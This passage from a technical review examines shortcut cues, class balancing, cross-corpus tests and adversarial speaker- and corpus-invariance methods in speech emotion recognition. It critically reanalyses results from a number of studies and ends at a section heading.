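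To remove the association, researchers have to balance the labels within each value of the cue. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) describes the simplest method, which cuts every combination of label and cue to the size of the smallest. In the table above, that leaves 20 clips in each cell and discards 120 of the 200. The corpus then no longer predicts the emotion. Giving more weight to clips in small cells keeps all the data, but *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) reports that this worked in a simple example only if training stopped early enough.

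*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that balancing classes alone can be surprisingly effective at raising accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of label and spurious cue. The model may still be using the cue, however. If that combination belongs to a rare class, the model can improve on it by choosing that class more often.

Balancing emotion classes within each value of a cue, such as each speaker, is often impossible with emotional speech data. The Odyssey training data have 1,139 fearful clips and 1,391 speakers, so at least 252 speakers have no fearful clip. Pooled corpora can have the same problem when some of them lack a class. *SEDTalker* (2026), a facial animation system, combines nine English corpora and weights the classes by their frequency in the whole pool. One class, "upset", corresponds to IEMOCAP's "frustrated" label. If the other corpora supply no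 such clips, then knowing that a clip comes from IEMOCAP is a strong clue to "upset", whatever weight the class receives.

RAVDESS shows that a classifier can memorise how individuals sound when angry even if the emotions are perfectly balanced within each speaker. The Odyssey and Interspeech challenges prevent this shortcut from raising test scores by testing on speakers who are not in the training data, not by balancing the emotions.

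### Why balanced scores are low

The best score on the Interspeech test, 44.02%, is well above the 12.5% a classifier could get without using the clips but far below the accuracies of over 90% on acted corpora. Balancing the test set removed the reward for guessing "neutral", but the results of Jon and colleagues show that this reduces accuracy rather than macro-F1, the measure the challenge used to rank entrants. The low score therefore does not show that the balanced test removed the classifiers' shortcuts.

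Words remain a useful cue to emotion on balanced data. In *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition Through Attentive Pooling*, Leygue, Sabourin and colleagues (2025) scored 31.7% macro-F1 with transcripts alone on a balanced development set, compared with 29.2% for audio alone. Dutta and colleagues reached 32.8% by giving transcripts to a general language model that had not been trained for emotion recognition on the corpus.

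Dutta and colleagues' scores for each emotion, again on balanced data, suggest that some emotions are intrinsically hard to recognise from these clips.

| Emotion | F1, WavLM on audio | F1, untrained language model on text | F1, complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 55.9% | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| Sadness | 50.6% | 40.7% | 55.6% |
| Anger | 49.7% | 32.5% | 51.5% |
| Surprise | 34.9% | 32.9% | 42.8% |
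| Neutral | 33.1% | 31.2% | 40.3% |
| Disgust | 18.9% | 33.3% | 36.1% |
| Fear | 12.2% | 29.2% | 26.4% |
| Contempt | 20.0% | 22.4% | 22.9% |

The complete system scored lowest on three of the rarest emotions in training. Scarcity probably explains much of the audio model's difficulty with fear, since the language model, which did not learn from the training counts, scored more than twice as high. But the language model also scored lowest on contempt, and neutral speech had a fairly low score in every column despite being by far the most common label. Goncalves and colleagues found that the top three systems in the Odyssey challenge often mistook contempt, disgust and fear for anger, which may be because these emotions really are similar in speech.

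Raters also disagreed about the labels. In the Interspeech training data, 15,932 clips (19%) had no winning label, and Jon and colleagues found that raters agreed less on contempt and disgust than on other emotions. Some winning labels came from close votes. If two of five raters choose contempt and the other three each choose something different, the clip is labeled "contempt" even though most raters choose another label.

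*Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) measures such disagreement in MSP-Podcast 2.0 with a score that rises as the votes become more evenly spread. Disagreement was high (above 0.6) for 20.4% of the training clips and for 25.9% and 33.5% of the clips in two of the test sets. Test clips can therefore be more ambiguous than training clips, though neither of these sets is the balanced challenge set. This difference in ambiguity is another reason the assumption behind the frequency corrections can fail.

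Even a perfect classifier is therefore unlikely to score 100%. The organisers could estimate a more realistic limit by setting aside one rater's answer for each clip and scoring it against the other raters' majority answer. If individual raters also scored about 45%, the best systems would already match a typical listener at this task.

Such a comparison would still not show which cues the systems use. To find out, researchers could have a language model guess the emotion of each balanced test clip from its transcript, then score the audio systems separately on the clips it guessed right and the clips it guessed wrong. A system that relied heavily on words should do much worse on the second group, and its errors there should often match the language model's guesses. Because words and tone tend to agree, a fair test would also require the two groups to be equally easy for listeners who can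 hear the tone but cannot make out the words.

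## Tests on corpora the model has not seen

A balanced MSP-Podcast test set still consists of podcast clips that one team selected and labelled by one procedure. An out-of-domain test uses a corpus that played no part in training, so the speakers, microphones, sentences and label frequencies usually all change. A shortcut that depended on the old ones should stop working. Results vary widely. Classifiers scored close to chance on unfamiliar corpora in a 2024 benchmark, but the best classifier in a 2025 study scored higher on an unfamiliar corpus than on its own corpus.

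### Early cross-corpus tests

Researchers have long known that models tend to score lower on corpora they were not trained on. *Cross-Corpus Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2010) reports 1,800 evaluations on six databases, with several kinds of normalisation. Results were clearly worse when models were tested on a different corpus than when they were trained and tested on the same one.

Milner and colleagues later trained a recurrent network on each of four English corpora in turn, including eNTERFACE and RAVDESS. The network trained on eNTERFACE scored 95.6% on new eNTERFACE speakers and 74.7% on RAVDESS. That looks like a moderate fall, but the measure treats each clip as six yes-or-no questions, one per emotion. A network that labels an angry clip "sadness" is wrong about anger and sadness but right about the four emotions it ruled out, so it still earns 4/6. If $a$ is the share of clips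 given the right emotion, the reported score is

$$\frac{6a+4(1-a)}{6} = \frac{2+a}{3}.$$

Uniform guessing would score 72.2%. Solving for $a$ gives the ordinary accuracy, for which chance is 16.7%.

| Trained on | Accuracy on eNTERFACE | Accuracy on RAVDESS |
|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE | 87% | 24% |
| RAVDESS | 24% | 58% |

In eNTERFACE, each emotion has its own five sentences, and every speaker says them all. Milner and colleagues think this helped the eNTERFACE network on new speakers from that corpus. RAVDESS has no such cue, because its actors say the same two sentences in every emotion. The eNTERFACE network may therefore have started from a higher score, which would help explain why it fell by 63 points on the other corpus while the RAVDESS network fell by only 34. The difference in sentences cannot explain why the RAVDESS network also did so badly on eNTERFACE.

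### Near chance in one study, better than in-domain in another

For *SER Evals* (2024), Osman, Kaplan and Nadeem collected 19 corpora in 13 languages. They trained a small network on features from each of nine frozen encoders, one corpus at a time, and tested it on the same corpus and on others. The out-of-domain average covers only nine corpora, mostly acted and in six languages, whose labels they could map to the same set of about seven emotions. Whisper-large-v2 had an average macro-F1 of 0.78 in-domain and 0.19 out-of-domain. With seven emotions, a program that ignores the audio cannot score above 1/7, or about 0.14.

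The in-domain figure probably overstates performance. It covers all 19 corpora, six of which have six speakers or fewer. One has a single speaker, who must have appeared in both the training and test data. Osman and colleagues do not say how they split the others. The out-of-domain figure may also overstate performance slightly, because they applied logit adjustment using the label frequencies of the test corpus, which a developer would not normally know.

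Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained their 43 audio models on 44,586 MSP-Podcast clips covering four emotions and tested them on MSP-Podcast, EMO-DB and IEMOCAP. These are the UARs of six models from the first phase of the study, which used the same training settings for every model.

| Model | MSP-Podcast | EMO-DB | IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, already trained on MSP-Podcast ratings | 0.609 | 0.806 | 0.617 |
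| HuBERT large | 0.570 | 0.756 | 0.544 |
| CNN14 | 0.524 | 0.715 | 0.429 |
| ResNet50, an image network | 0.510 | 0.691 | 0.470 |
| Small network on hand-designed features from 2011 | 0.502 | 0.630 | 0.503 |
| Small network on eGeMAPS features | 0.479 | 0.530 | 0.491 |

All six did better on EMO-DB than on MSP-Podcast. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues attribute this to EMO-DB containing acted and very typical expressions of each emotion.

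To score as it did on EMO-DB, the best model must have learned some acoustic signs of emotion that carry over to another language and setting. EMO-DB is in German, its actors do not appear in the podcasts, and they say the same ten sentences in every emotion. A classifier that relied entirely on podcast hosts' voices, podcast topics or English words would therefore score about 0.25 there. The model may still have used shortcuts on the podcasts.

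The result on IEMOCAP is harder to interpret because the words spoken there can help a model recognise the emotion. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned language models on automatic transcripts of MSP-Podcast, and the best of them, Llama-2, reached a UAR of 0.564, almost the same as HuBERT large achieved from the audio. Wav2vec 2.0 gave the same answer as Llama-2 for 55.6% of clips, compared with 45.1% for EfficientNet, an image network applied to spectrograms. The team suggests that wav2vec 2.0 had learned to use the words. Some of the extra agreement would arise anyway, because wav2vec 2.0 was right more often than EfficientNet. But a model that had learned what angry people say on podcasts could probably recognise some of the same language in an IEMOCAP quarrel about lost luggage.

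### Rankings and levels

Models that did well on MSP-Podcast also tended to do well on other corpora. The rank correlation between their MSP-Podcast and EMO-DB scores was 0.91, and for IEMOCAP it was 0.84, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that the best in-domain model will also be the best model for other corpora.

These correlations are somewhat inflated. Ten of the 43 models failed to learn anything and scored 0.25 on all three corpora. Models that fail everywhere raise the correlation, but a developer would never consider using them. For the other 33 models, the correlations are about 0.81 and 0.68.

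City noise as loud as the speech largely preserved the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.95 between clean and noisy scores, although it lowered the best model's UAR from 0.609 to 0.546. A model's year of introduction barely correlated with its score on a new corpus (0.11 and 0.10). The comparison by year depends heavily on training settings. Tuning raised HuBERT large's score on MSP-Podcast from 0.570 to 0.624, and the models that failed include the base version of HuBERT and two versions of wav2vec 2.0.

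The averages in *SER Evals* show a similar pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between in-domain and out-of-domain scores across nine encoders. In these studies, encoders that score higher in-domain therefore tend to score higher out-of-domain, and the results differ only in how much performance drops.

One way to measure this is to compare a model trained on corpus A with one trained on the test corpus, B. If $S_{A\to B}$ is the score of the first on B and $S_{B\to B}$ the score of the second, then

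$$\text{share kept} = \frac{S_{A\to B}-S_{\text{chance}}}{S_{B\to B}-S_{\text{chance}}}.$$

Pešán and colleagues list a UAR of 0.71 for a speech model trained and tested on IEMOCAP. The best podcast model kept 80% of that model's margin above chance, or (0.617 − 0.25)/(0.71 − 0.25). For Whisper-large-v2, the averages in *SER Evals* give 8%, or (0.194 − 0.143)/(0.782 − 0.143). This figure is rough because the two averages cover different corpora, but even if the true in-domain score were only 0.60, it would be 11%. Hard test corpora cannot explain such a difference, because the encoders did well on them, or on similar ones, when trained and tested on the same corpus.

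The two studies differ in at least five other ways: the language, the encoder and whether it was fine-tuned, the number of emotions, the size of the training corpus, and whether the training speech was acted or natural. No experiment has started from one study's design and changed these one at a time to match the other's, but later studies have partly tested several of them.

### Greek actors and German listeners

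*Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking* (Phukan, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) compares eight frozen encoders on five acted corpora: CREMA-D and RAVDESS in English, EMO-DB in German, MESD in Mexican Spanish and AESDD in Greek. It uses only the five emotions that all the corpora share, so guessing gives about 20% accuracy. The paper tests whether TRILLsson, an encoder built to capture how people speak rather than what they say, transfers better than the encoders in earlier benchmarks.

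It did so on every pair of corpora. With a small convolutional network on top, TRILLsson averaged 91.4% in-domain and 63.5% over the 20 transfers from one corpus to another. Phukan and colleagues do not say whether the same speakers appeared in different in-domain folds, but such overlap cannot have raised the scores on other corpora.

The results suggest that a change of language lowers scores only modestly. The two transfers between English corpora averaged 67.3%, and the 18 between languages averaged 63.1%. The highest score, 91.1%, came from training on Greek actors and testing on German ones. Something other than language must therefore explain at least part of the near-chance scores in *SER Evals*.

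The choice of encoder made more difference. These are accuracies for six of the eight on the two English corpora.

| Encoder | Train and test on CREMA-D | Train on CREMA-D, test on RAVDESS | Train on RAVDESS, test on CREMA-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRILLsson | 79.7% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| XLS-R | 74.7% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| WavLM | 71.4% | 32.3% | 33.3% |
| Whisper | 71.1% | 64.6% | 38.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 69.2% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
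| x-vector | 68.1% | 41.2% | 37.9% |

WavLM and Whisper performed equally well on CREMA-D but were 32 points apart on RAVDESS. Both were tested on the same clips with the same labels, so neither the difficulty of RAVDESS nor a different definition of "anger" can explain the gap. The classifier trained on WavLM features must have learned a rule that suits RAVDESS less well. That rule could depend on the CREMA-D actors' voices or the recording channel, or it could use genuine signs of emotion that WavLM represents differently when the microphone changes. When the training and test corpora were swapped, the two encoders were only 5.5 points apart, so Whisper's advantage depends on the training corpus.

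The x-vector encoder was trained to recognise speakers, yet it transferred better than WavLM in both directions. A classifier does not necessarily depend on speaker identity just because its encoder represents it clearly.

EMO-DB was generally the easiest test. When trained on the other four corpora, TRILLsson averaged 77.1% on EMO-DB, compared with 55.0% on CREMA-D and 53.6% on MESD, whose clips are single words, some spoken by children. This supports the view that the podcast models' high scores on EMO-DB are partly due to the corpus, whose usual release leaves out clips that listeners found ambiguous. Giordano and colleagues measured the effect of listener agreement in Emozionalmente, their Italian corpus, which has five listeners' votes for every clip. Classifiers trained on the listeners' most frequent choice were right for 92.3% of the test clips on which all five agreed, but for only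 48.4% of those with a tied vote.

A hard test corpus can reverse the usual order of in-domain and out-of-domain scores. *SpEmoC* (2026) reports results for a model that uses several kinds of input, such as faces and speech. When trained on CAER, a corpus of television clips, the model had a macro-F1 of 12.7% on CAER and 21.2% on MELD, which consists of dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*. When trained on MELD, it scored 17.6% on CAER, higher than the version trained on CAER. The "share kept" formula treats the in-domain score as an upper limit, but these results, though not from speech alone, show that it is not always one.

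### Four emotions or seven

Moving from seven emotions to four raises the chance level from 14% to 25%. It also removes some of the hardest distinctions. In Emozionalmente, listeners most often confused fear with sadness, joy with surprise, and disgust with sadness. Giordano and colleagues found that classifiers confused the same pairs most. These three pairs account for about 40% of the clips where listeners chose an emotion other than the intended one, and none of them can occur in a test limited to anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech.

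*SER Evals* may show the same effect. Osman and colleagues found that classifiers transferred best to an Urdu corpus and to AESDD, and suggest that these share more features with other corpora. A simpler explanation is that the Urdu corpus has only four emotions and AESDD five. Rescoring the seven-emotion classifiers on four emotions would show how much this matters. The team has published its full results and training logs, but no such analysis seems to exist.

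Transfer can still be poor with a small number of emotions. Vo, Hoang and Do (2026), in *SETEAB*, designed a network with about half a million weights and trained it from scratch on spectrograms. They tested it on all 12 transfers between IEMOCAP, MELD, RAVDESS and SAVEE. The network's mean accuracy was 37.5%, compared with 34.3% for the next best small network and 27.7% for wav2vec 2.0.

Vo and colleagues do not say how many emotions these tests covered. All 12 scores for their network are multiples of 1/240, apart from rounding, which suggests that each test set had 240 clips. SAVEE has 60 clips for each emotion except neutral, so 240 clips would fit four equally represented emotions, with a chance level of 25%. If so, the network was only 12.5 points above chance, and each score has a margin of error of about six points. Most of the wav2vec 2.0 scores are not multiples of 1/240, so those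 tests may have used different clips or averaged several runs.

The results on IEMOCAP suggest that the training corpus matters more than the number of emotions, as scores rose with the size of that corpus. The small network scored 30.4% after training on SAVEE (480 clips), 37.5% after RAVDESS (1,440) and 47.1% after MELD (about 13,700). The 2011 features in the replication study reached a UAR of 50.3% after training on 44,586 podcast clips. The comparison is loose because the last figure comes from a different network and measure, and the two larger corpora also contain more varied and less theatrical speech than the two smaller ones. A large corpus is not always necessary, since training on AESDD, with around 600 clips, was enough for a score of 91.1% on EMO-DB.

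The replication results also make fine-tuning an unlikely explanation for the conflict. Small networks trained on hand-designed features had no pre-trained encoder to fine-tune, yet they reached UARs of up to 0.649 on EMO-DB. Frozen TRILLsson features also transferred well. Fine-tuning may still help, but none of these studies compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same encoder on the same transfers.

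### Acted to natural, and back

Perhaps a classifier trained on natural speech learns subtle signs of emotion that also occur in acted speech, while one trained on acted speech learns only exaggerated signs. The replication study tested transfer only from natural to acted speech. Osman and colleagues mostly tested transfer between acted corpora. They tested each pair in both directions but report only averages for each training corpus and each test corpus.

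*VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, March 2026) reports results for two audio language models, each fine-tuned separately on each of four English corpora and tested on all four. The question lists the possible answers, so a model trained on four emotions can be asked to choose among eight. These are the macro-F1 scores of Qwen2-Audio, with the number of emotions in brackets.

| Fine-tuned on | CREMA-D (6) | IEMOCAP (4) | MELD (7) | MSP-Podcast (8) |
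|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 91.1% | 79.9% | 30.7% | 25.8% |
| IEMOCAP | 76.8% | 82.4% | 24.7% | 31.5% |
| MELD | 86.6% | 81.6% | 39.3% | 34.1% |
| MSP-Podcast | 78.6% | 68.1% | 30.8% | 29.2% |

A model fine-tuned on podcasts scored 78.6% on CREMA-D, while one fine-tuned on CREMA-D scored 25.8% on podcasts. Almost all of this gap comes from the difficulty of the test corpora, since even the model fine-tuned on podcasts scored only 29.2% on podcasts. Compared with a model fine-tuned on the test corpus, and taking $1/K$ as the chance level, the transferred model kept 83% of the above-chance score from podcasts to CREMA-D and 80% in the other direction. Natural training data therefore had no clear advantage for this pair.

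MELD was the best source of training data for Qwen2-Audio, but in *SER Evals*, training on MELD led to much worse transfer than training on BAUM, a Turkish corpus. MELD is also hard to place on a scale from acted to natural, because its speech comes from actors performing a script but was not produced for a dataset. These results give little support to the idea that natural training data generally transfer better.

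A serious problem is that the models may have seen the test corpora before fine-tuning, even though the corpora were not used in fine-tuning itself. The published training data of Audio Flamingo 3, the other model in *VoxEmo*, include both IEMOCAP and MELD. Alibaba has not disclosed the training data of Qwen2-Audio, so nobody outside the company can check whether they include the test corpora.

Some of Qwen2-Audio's scores suggest that it may have been trained on the test clips. After fine-tuning on MELD, it scored 81.6% on IEMOCAP. EmoBox, an earlier benchmark, lists 73.1% for a conventional classifier trained on IEMOCAP itself. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2-Audio scored 67.6% on RAVDESS but 13.4% on MEAD, given the same simple instruction. Both corpora consist of acted English speech with eight emotions, but researchers use RAVDESS much more, so it is more likely to be in a training set. The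 gap could also arise because MEAD is harder or its labels suit the model less well.

The fine-tuning changed less than 0.15% of each model's weights and did not change the audio encoder. Fine-tuning may have taught Qwen2-Audio more about how to answer the question than about how emotions sound. This would help explain why fine-tuning on MELD or IEMOCAP gave better results on MSP-Podcast than fine-tuning on MSP-Podcast itself.

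Fine-tuning Audio Flamingo 3 on MSP-Podcast lowered its score on CREMA-D to 36.6%, which is 23.2 points below its best result without fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit the model. Qwen2-Audio improved by 9.1 points on the same transfer, so Audio Flamingo 3's score alone does not show that training on podcasts is useless for recognizing acted emotion.

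### The same word for different things

A classifier that has accurately learned how one corpus labels anger can still fail on another corpus whose labellers applied the term differently. Better microphones or a larger training set will not resolve this difference in labelling.

Such differences are unsurprising because emotion corpora usually have completely different sets of emotions and obtain their emotional speech in different ways, as *Unsupervised Learning in Cross-Corpus* noted. The choice of labels affects what each one covers. IEMOCAP has far more clips labelled "frustration" than "anger", and in a corpus without "frustration", many similar clips would probably be labelled angry. Most researchers discard the frustrated clips, which leaves a narrower kind of anger than other corpora may contain.

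Results also depend on what the labellers could perceive. IEMOCAP's labellers could see the speakers' faces and follow the conversation, while MSP-Podcast's judged short excerpts. The labels in RAVDESS and SAVEE do not depend on listeners.

*Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes models trained on MSP-Podcast with several rules for combining the raters' votes and tested on MSP-IMPROV. Some rules assign a label only if one emotion wins the vote, while others keep every emotion that enough raters chose. A clip whose raters are split between anger and sadness can therefore have no label, one label or two, depending on the rule.

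Researchers must also translate between label sets before running a cross-corpus test. Osman and colleagues mapped the labels of 19 corpora to eight classes. If such a mapping puts "excited" under "happiness" in one corpus but another corpus has no equivalent label, the mismatch looks like poor generalisation.

Adding a corpus to the training data can reveal a conflict of this kind. *Distilled HuBERT for Mobile Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports that adding 4,900 CREMA-D clips to IEMOCAP training data raised macro-F1 on IEMOCAP by 1.4% but lowered recall for sadness by 2.9%. The paper's explanation is that CREMA-D's actors perform a "theatrical variant" of sadness, which shifted the boundary between sad and neutral speech. If that is right, the conflict between the corpora had a small effect.

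### How much intended and perceived labels differ

Emozionalmente labels the same recordings with both the intended emotion and the emotion listeners heard, so the two can be compared directly. In the October 2026 study, Giordano and colleagues found that the listeners' most frequent choice matched the intended emotion for 79.1% of the 6,902 clips, while individual votes matched it 66.4% of the time. The match rate was highest for neutral speech (92%) and lowest for fear (67%). All five listeners chose the same emotion for 1,792 clips, and it was always the intended one.

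A classifier that always identified the intended emotion would therefore score 79.1% against the listeners' choices. Someone unaware that the labels had changed might mistake the missing 21 points for a failure to generalise.

The study also separates the effect of the training labels from that of the test labels. Classifiers trained on the intended emotions had an average UAR of 73.9% against the listeners' choices, and those trained on the listeners' choices averaged 73.1% on the same test. Training on labels that did not match the test labels therefore did not lower the average score. The best scores for the two kinds of label differ by about eight points, probably mostly because of the test labels.

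This kind of mismatch cannot by itself produce results like those in *SER Evals*. If a classifier matches one set of labels on a share $a$ of the clips, and the two sets agree on a share $g$, then it must match the second set on at least

$$a+g-1$$

of them. With $a = 0.78$ and $g = 0.79$, that is 57%. Macro-F1 is not the same as accuracy, but on fairly balanced data the two should be close enough to rule out a fall from 0.78 to 0.19.

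Other kinds of mismatch could be much larger. In Emozionalmente, speakers and listeners used the same seven emotions, and the actors were trying to make the emotion recognisable. Podcast guests are not trying to do this, and their speech has no intended label to compare with the raters' choice. For two separate corpora, $g$ is unknown because no clip has labels from both procedures. Researchers could estimate it by giving a few hundred IEMOCAP and EMO-DB clips to raters who follow MSP-Podcast's instructions. If those raters agreed with the original labels on 90% of the clips, label mismatch would be a minor problem for tests between these corpora, but if they agreed on only 50%, much of the published evidence for poor generalisation would need to be re-examined.

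Giordano and colleagues mention an earlier finding that classifiers trained on Emozionalmente's intended labels transferred poorly to other corpora. They point out that this finding cannot show whether the labels caused the poor transfer, because the speakers, acoustics, mix of emotions and labelling method all changed together.

### Why one score cannot identify the cue

A model can use speaker, channel, words and label frequencies as shortcuts. Each can stay as it was in training or change, which makes 16 combinations. An ordinary test with shared speakers keeps all four the same, and a test on another corpus usually changes all four. The other 14 combinations remain untested, so these two tests cannot show how much of the fall in accuracy comes from each cue. Testing on more corpora does not help if all four cues change each time.

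Testing the cues one at a time helps but can also mislead. A classifier trained on SAVEE might be able to identify the emotion either from the sentence or from having memorised how each man sounds in each emotion. Its accuracy would not fall on a new speaker reading the old sentences, because the sentences suffice, or on the familiar speakers reading new sentences, because their voices suffice. On a new corpus, where both cues are missing, its accuracy would fall to chance. Only the cross-corpus test would expose the problem, but it would not show that the cause was a pair of cues, each able to replace the other.

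A high score on an unseen corpus is easier to interpret than a low one. If a classifier scores well on a corpus that lacks a particular cue, it cannot be relying on that cue alone. A low score could result from a shortcut, but it has several other possible causes. To separate these causes, researchers need test clips that differ from the training corpus in one known respect at a time, and clips that differ in two respects at once where one cue might substitute for another.

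## Attempts to remove or balance the cues

Some researchers respond to shortcuts by changing the classifier so that its internal features contain less information about the speaker or the corpus. Others change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the emotion. Class weighting and logit adjustment do neither, since they correct only for how often each label occurs overall.

A better score after cues are removed or balanced does not prove that the classifier has stopped using a shortcut, because the method may also have added speech or made training more stable. A stronger study would show that the classifier used the cue less after the change than before, and would include a control with the same amount of data. Polak and colleagues included such a control when they equalised the share of depressed speakers across corpora, but studies of emotion recognition rarely do.

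### Training an encoder to hide a cue

In adversarial training, an encoder feeds two classifiers. One learns to predict the emotion and the other learns to predict a cue, such as the speaker or the corpus. Training adjusts the encoder so that the emotion classifier does better and the cue classifier does worse. The encoder minimises

$$L_{\text{emotion}} - \lambda L_{\text{cue}},$$

while the cue classifier minimises $L_{\text{cue}}$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight hiding the cue receives. *Towards adversarial learning of speaker-invariant representation for speech emotion recognition* (2019) applies the method to speakers and describes the usual implementation, a gradient reversal layer. This layer passes features forward unchanged, but reverses the sign of the corrections that flow back from the cue classifier into the encoder.

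Gideon, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019), in *Barking up the Right Tree*, could not get gradient reversal to work reliably and proposed an alternative called ADDoG. Instead of predicting a corpus label, its second network, the critic, learns to give high numbers to clips from one corpus and low numbers to clips from the other. Because training keeps the critic's weights within a small range, the difference between the two averages estimates how far apart the corpora's features are. After every five critic updates, one encoder update moves the features of the two corpora closer together while still fitting the emotion labels.

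Gideon and colleagues tested ADDoG on IEMOCAP and MSP-Improv, classifying valence into three levels, for which chance is 33.3%. Unweighted average recall rose from 43.9% to 47.4% on IEMOCAP and from 43.2% to 44.4% on MSP-Improv. ADDoG trained on the test clips without their labels, which gave it an advantage over the baseline and means it can be used only when the target setting is known in advance. They also tested it on mobile phone calls. With up to 800 labelled calls, ADDoG helped about as much as doubling the number of labelled calls. With 3,200, it did no better than training on the calls alone. They did not check whether a new classifier could still identify the corpus from the features.

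Milner and colleagues used gradient reversal on a pool of eNTERFACE, RAVDESS, IEMOCAP and MOSEI, a corpus of YouTube videos. They compared the adversarial network with an ordinary one trained on the same data. When the scores are converted to ordinary accuracy, the adversarial network gained about 3 points on RAVDESS and lost about 3 on eNTERFACE, or seven and five test clips respectively. All four corpora were also in the training data, so the experiment did not test performance on a new corpus. It does illustrate a limit of the method, since a network can remove information that identifies the corpus while still using eNTERFACE's emotion-specific sentences.

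### When the emotion reveals the cue

In the earlier example, corpus A has 80 angry and 20 neutral clips, and corpus B has the reverse. If an encoder kept only the emotion, a second classifier could still identify the corpus for 80% of the clips by predicting "A" for anger and "B" for neutral. Adversarial training would penalise this ideal encoder, which could avoid the penalty only by representing angry and neutral speech more similarly.

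The damage has a minimum size. If the features have the same distribution in both corpora, the emotion classifier must answer "angry" for the same share $s$ of clips in each. Its error rate is then at least $|0.8-s|$ in A and $|0.2-s|$ in B, so

$$e_A + e_B \ge |P(\text{angry}\mid A) - P(\text{angry}\mid B)| = 0.6.$$

Even the best classifier would mislabel 30% of the clips on average. The same argument applies to a speaker who is angry more often than others. In practice, a small $\lambda$ only partly hides the cue, which limits the loss.

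Balancing the labels removes this conflict, but other risks remain. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* that words, identity, accent and emotion are fused in the speech signal, so simple attempts to remove one often make a system worse at its task.

One remedy is to compare the corpora separately for each emotion. If $Z$ stands for the features, $C$ for the cue and $Y$ for the emotion, ordinary adversarial training aims for

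$$P(Z \mid C) = P(Z), \quad\text{and the class-aware version for}\quad P(Z \mid Y, C) = P(Z \mid Y).$$

The ideal encoder satisfies the second condition even if anger is more common in one corpus. But when the new corpus has no labels, the method relies on the classifier's predictions of which clips are angry.

*Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (Kaloga and Kodrasi, November 2026) compared gradient reversal, a class-aware version of it, and DALN, which has no separate corpus classifier. All three methods used a frozen HuBERT encoder and unlabelled speech from the target corpus. The table gives the average change in UAR relative to a classifier trained only on the original corpus.

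| Target | UAR without adaptation | Gradient reversal | Class-aware | DALN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another English corpus | 43.4% | −0.1 | +2.1 | +7.3 |
| A corpus in another language | 42.5% | −8.2 | −0.2 | +5.0 |
| The same corpus with added noise | 50.8% | −1.2 | +2.0 | +4.0 |

Gradient reversal lowered scores in ten of the twelve transfers between languages. The losses were largest when EMO-DB was one of the two corpora, averaging 14.7 points compared with 1.8 for the other transfers. EMO-DB has unequal classes, so some of the loss may come from the conflict between hiding the corpus and recognising the emotion. That conflict can't explain all of it, because gradient reversal also lowered the score by 19.6 points when the target was EMO-DB with added noise, which has the same mix of emotions as the original. Unstable training is another likely cause, since EMO-DB has only 535 clips.

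DALN compares the classifier's predictions across the two corpora. For a batch of clips, it arranges the probabilities in a table with one row per clip and one column per emotion, and computes the table's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. With 32 clips and four emotions, the norm is 11.3 if the predictions are confident and evenly spread over the emotions, 5.7 if they are confident but all for the same emotion, and 2.8 if every probability is 25%. Training adjusts the encoder to raise the norm for the new corpus to that of the original one.

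This method may work partly by discouraging the classifier from giving most unfamiliar clips the same label, which would raise UAR whether or not the classifier had used a shortcut. Kaloga and Kodrasi did not measure how well the corpus could be identified from the features before or after applying the method. They also did not test normalising each corpus with its own mean and standard deviation, the simplest use of unlabelled target speech.

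### Hiding the speaker

Gat and colleagues' adversarial method, speaker normalisation, alternates between two training tasks. The first trains the encoder and the emotion classifier to recognise emotion in IEMOCAP clips. The second uses more than 100,000 celebrity clips from another dataset, VoxCeleb, to train a speaker classifier, and adjusts the encoder to make that classifier less accurate. Because the speaker classifier is trained on VoxCeleb, the IEMOCAP clips need no speaker labels.

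The finished system needs to know nothing about a new speaker, whereas subtracting a person's own average pitch requires several of their clips.

After adversarial training, a new speaker classifier identified 45.9% of the VoxCeleb clips correctly from the encoder's features, down from 60.7% for the original HuBERT. Chance is below 0.1%, so most of the ability to recognise speakers remained. Some of the drop may have come from the emotion training rather than the adversary. Gat and colleagues did not report this figure for an encoder trained on emotion without the adversary, so the two effects can't be separated.

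Accuracy rose by 2.3 points on new IEMOCAP speakers and by 2.7 points on familiar ones. If the classifier had improved by relying less on memorised voices, the gap between the two should have narrowed, but it widened. The improvement may come from something else, such as the regularising effect of a large second dataset. A control that trained on VoxCeleb without reversing the gradient would test this.

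*SISER* (Choi, Kang and Kim, 2026) trains the encoder to produce features from which every training speaker seems equally likely. Gradient reversal instead rewards the encoder for making the speaker classifier wrong, which it could achieve by making one speaker sound like another. SISER also uses a much stronger speaker classifier, ECAPA-TDNN, which developers normally use to verify a speaker's identity.

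The paper reports a UAR on new IEMOCAP speakers of 56.5% without an adversary, 57.0% with gradient reversal and 60.6% with the new objective. Its results for individual test folds show a much smaller gain, averaging 59.2% without the adversary and 59.6% with it, and the adversarial system scores higher in only four of the ten folds. Choi and colleagues give the mean of the adversarial scores as 62.7%, but the scores they list average 59.6%. They did not test whether the adversary made speakers harder to identify.

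There is better evidence of a small benefit on unseen corpora. In *Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition*, Mi, Ma and Toda (2026) trained networks on four languages and tested them on a fifth, using none of its speech in training. Adding a speaker adversary, with the same training data, raised the average UAR from 80.1% to 82.3%. The German and French test sets contain only 38 and 42 clips, so one clip can change those scores by two points or more. But on 1,400 Mandarin clips the three gains were similar, between 1.7 and 2.2 points. Without a speaker probe, it is unclear whether the gain came from ignoring speaker identity.

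### Thirteen methods and a planted gender imbalance

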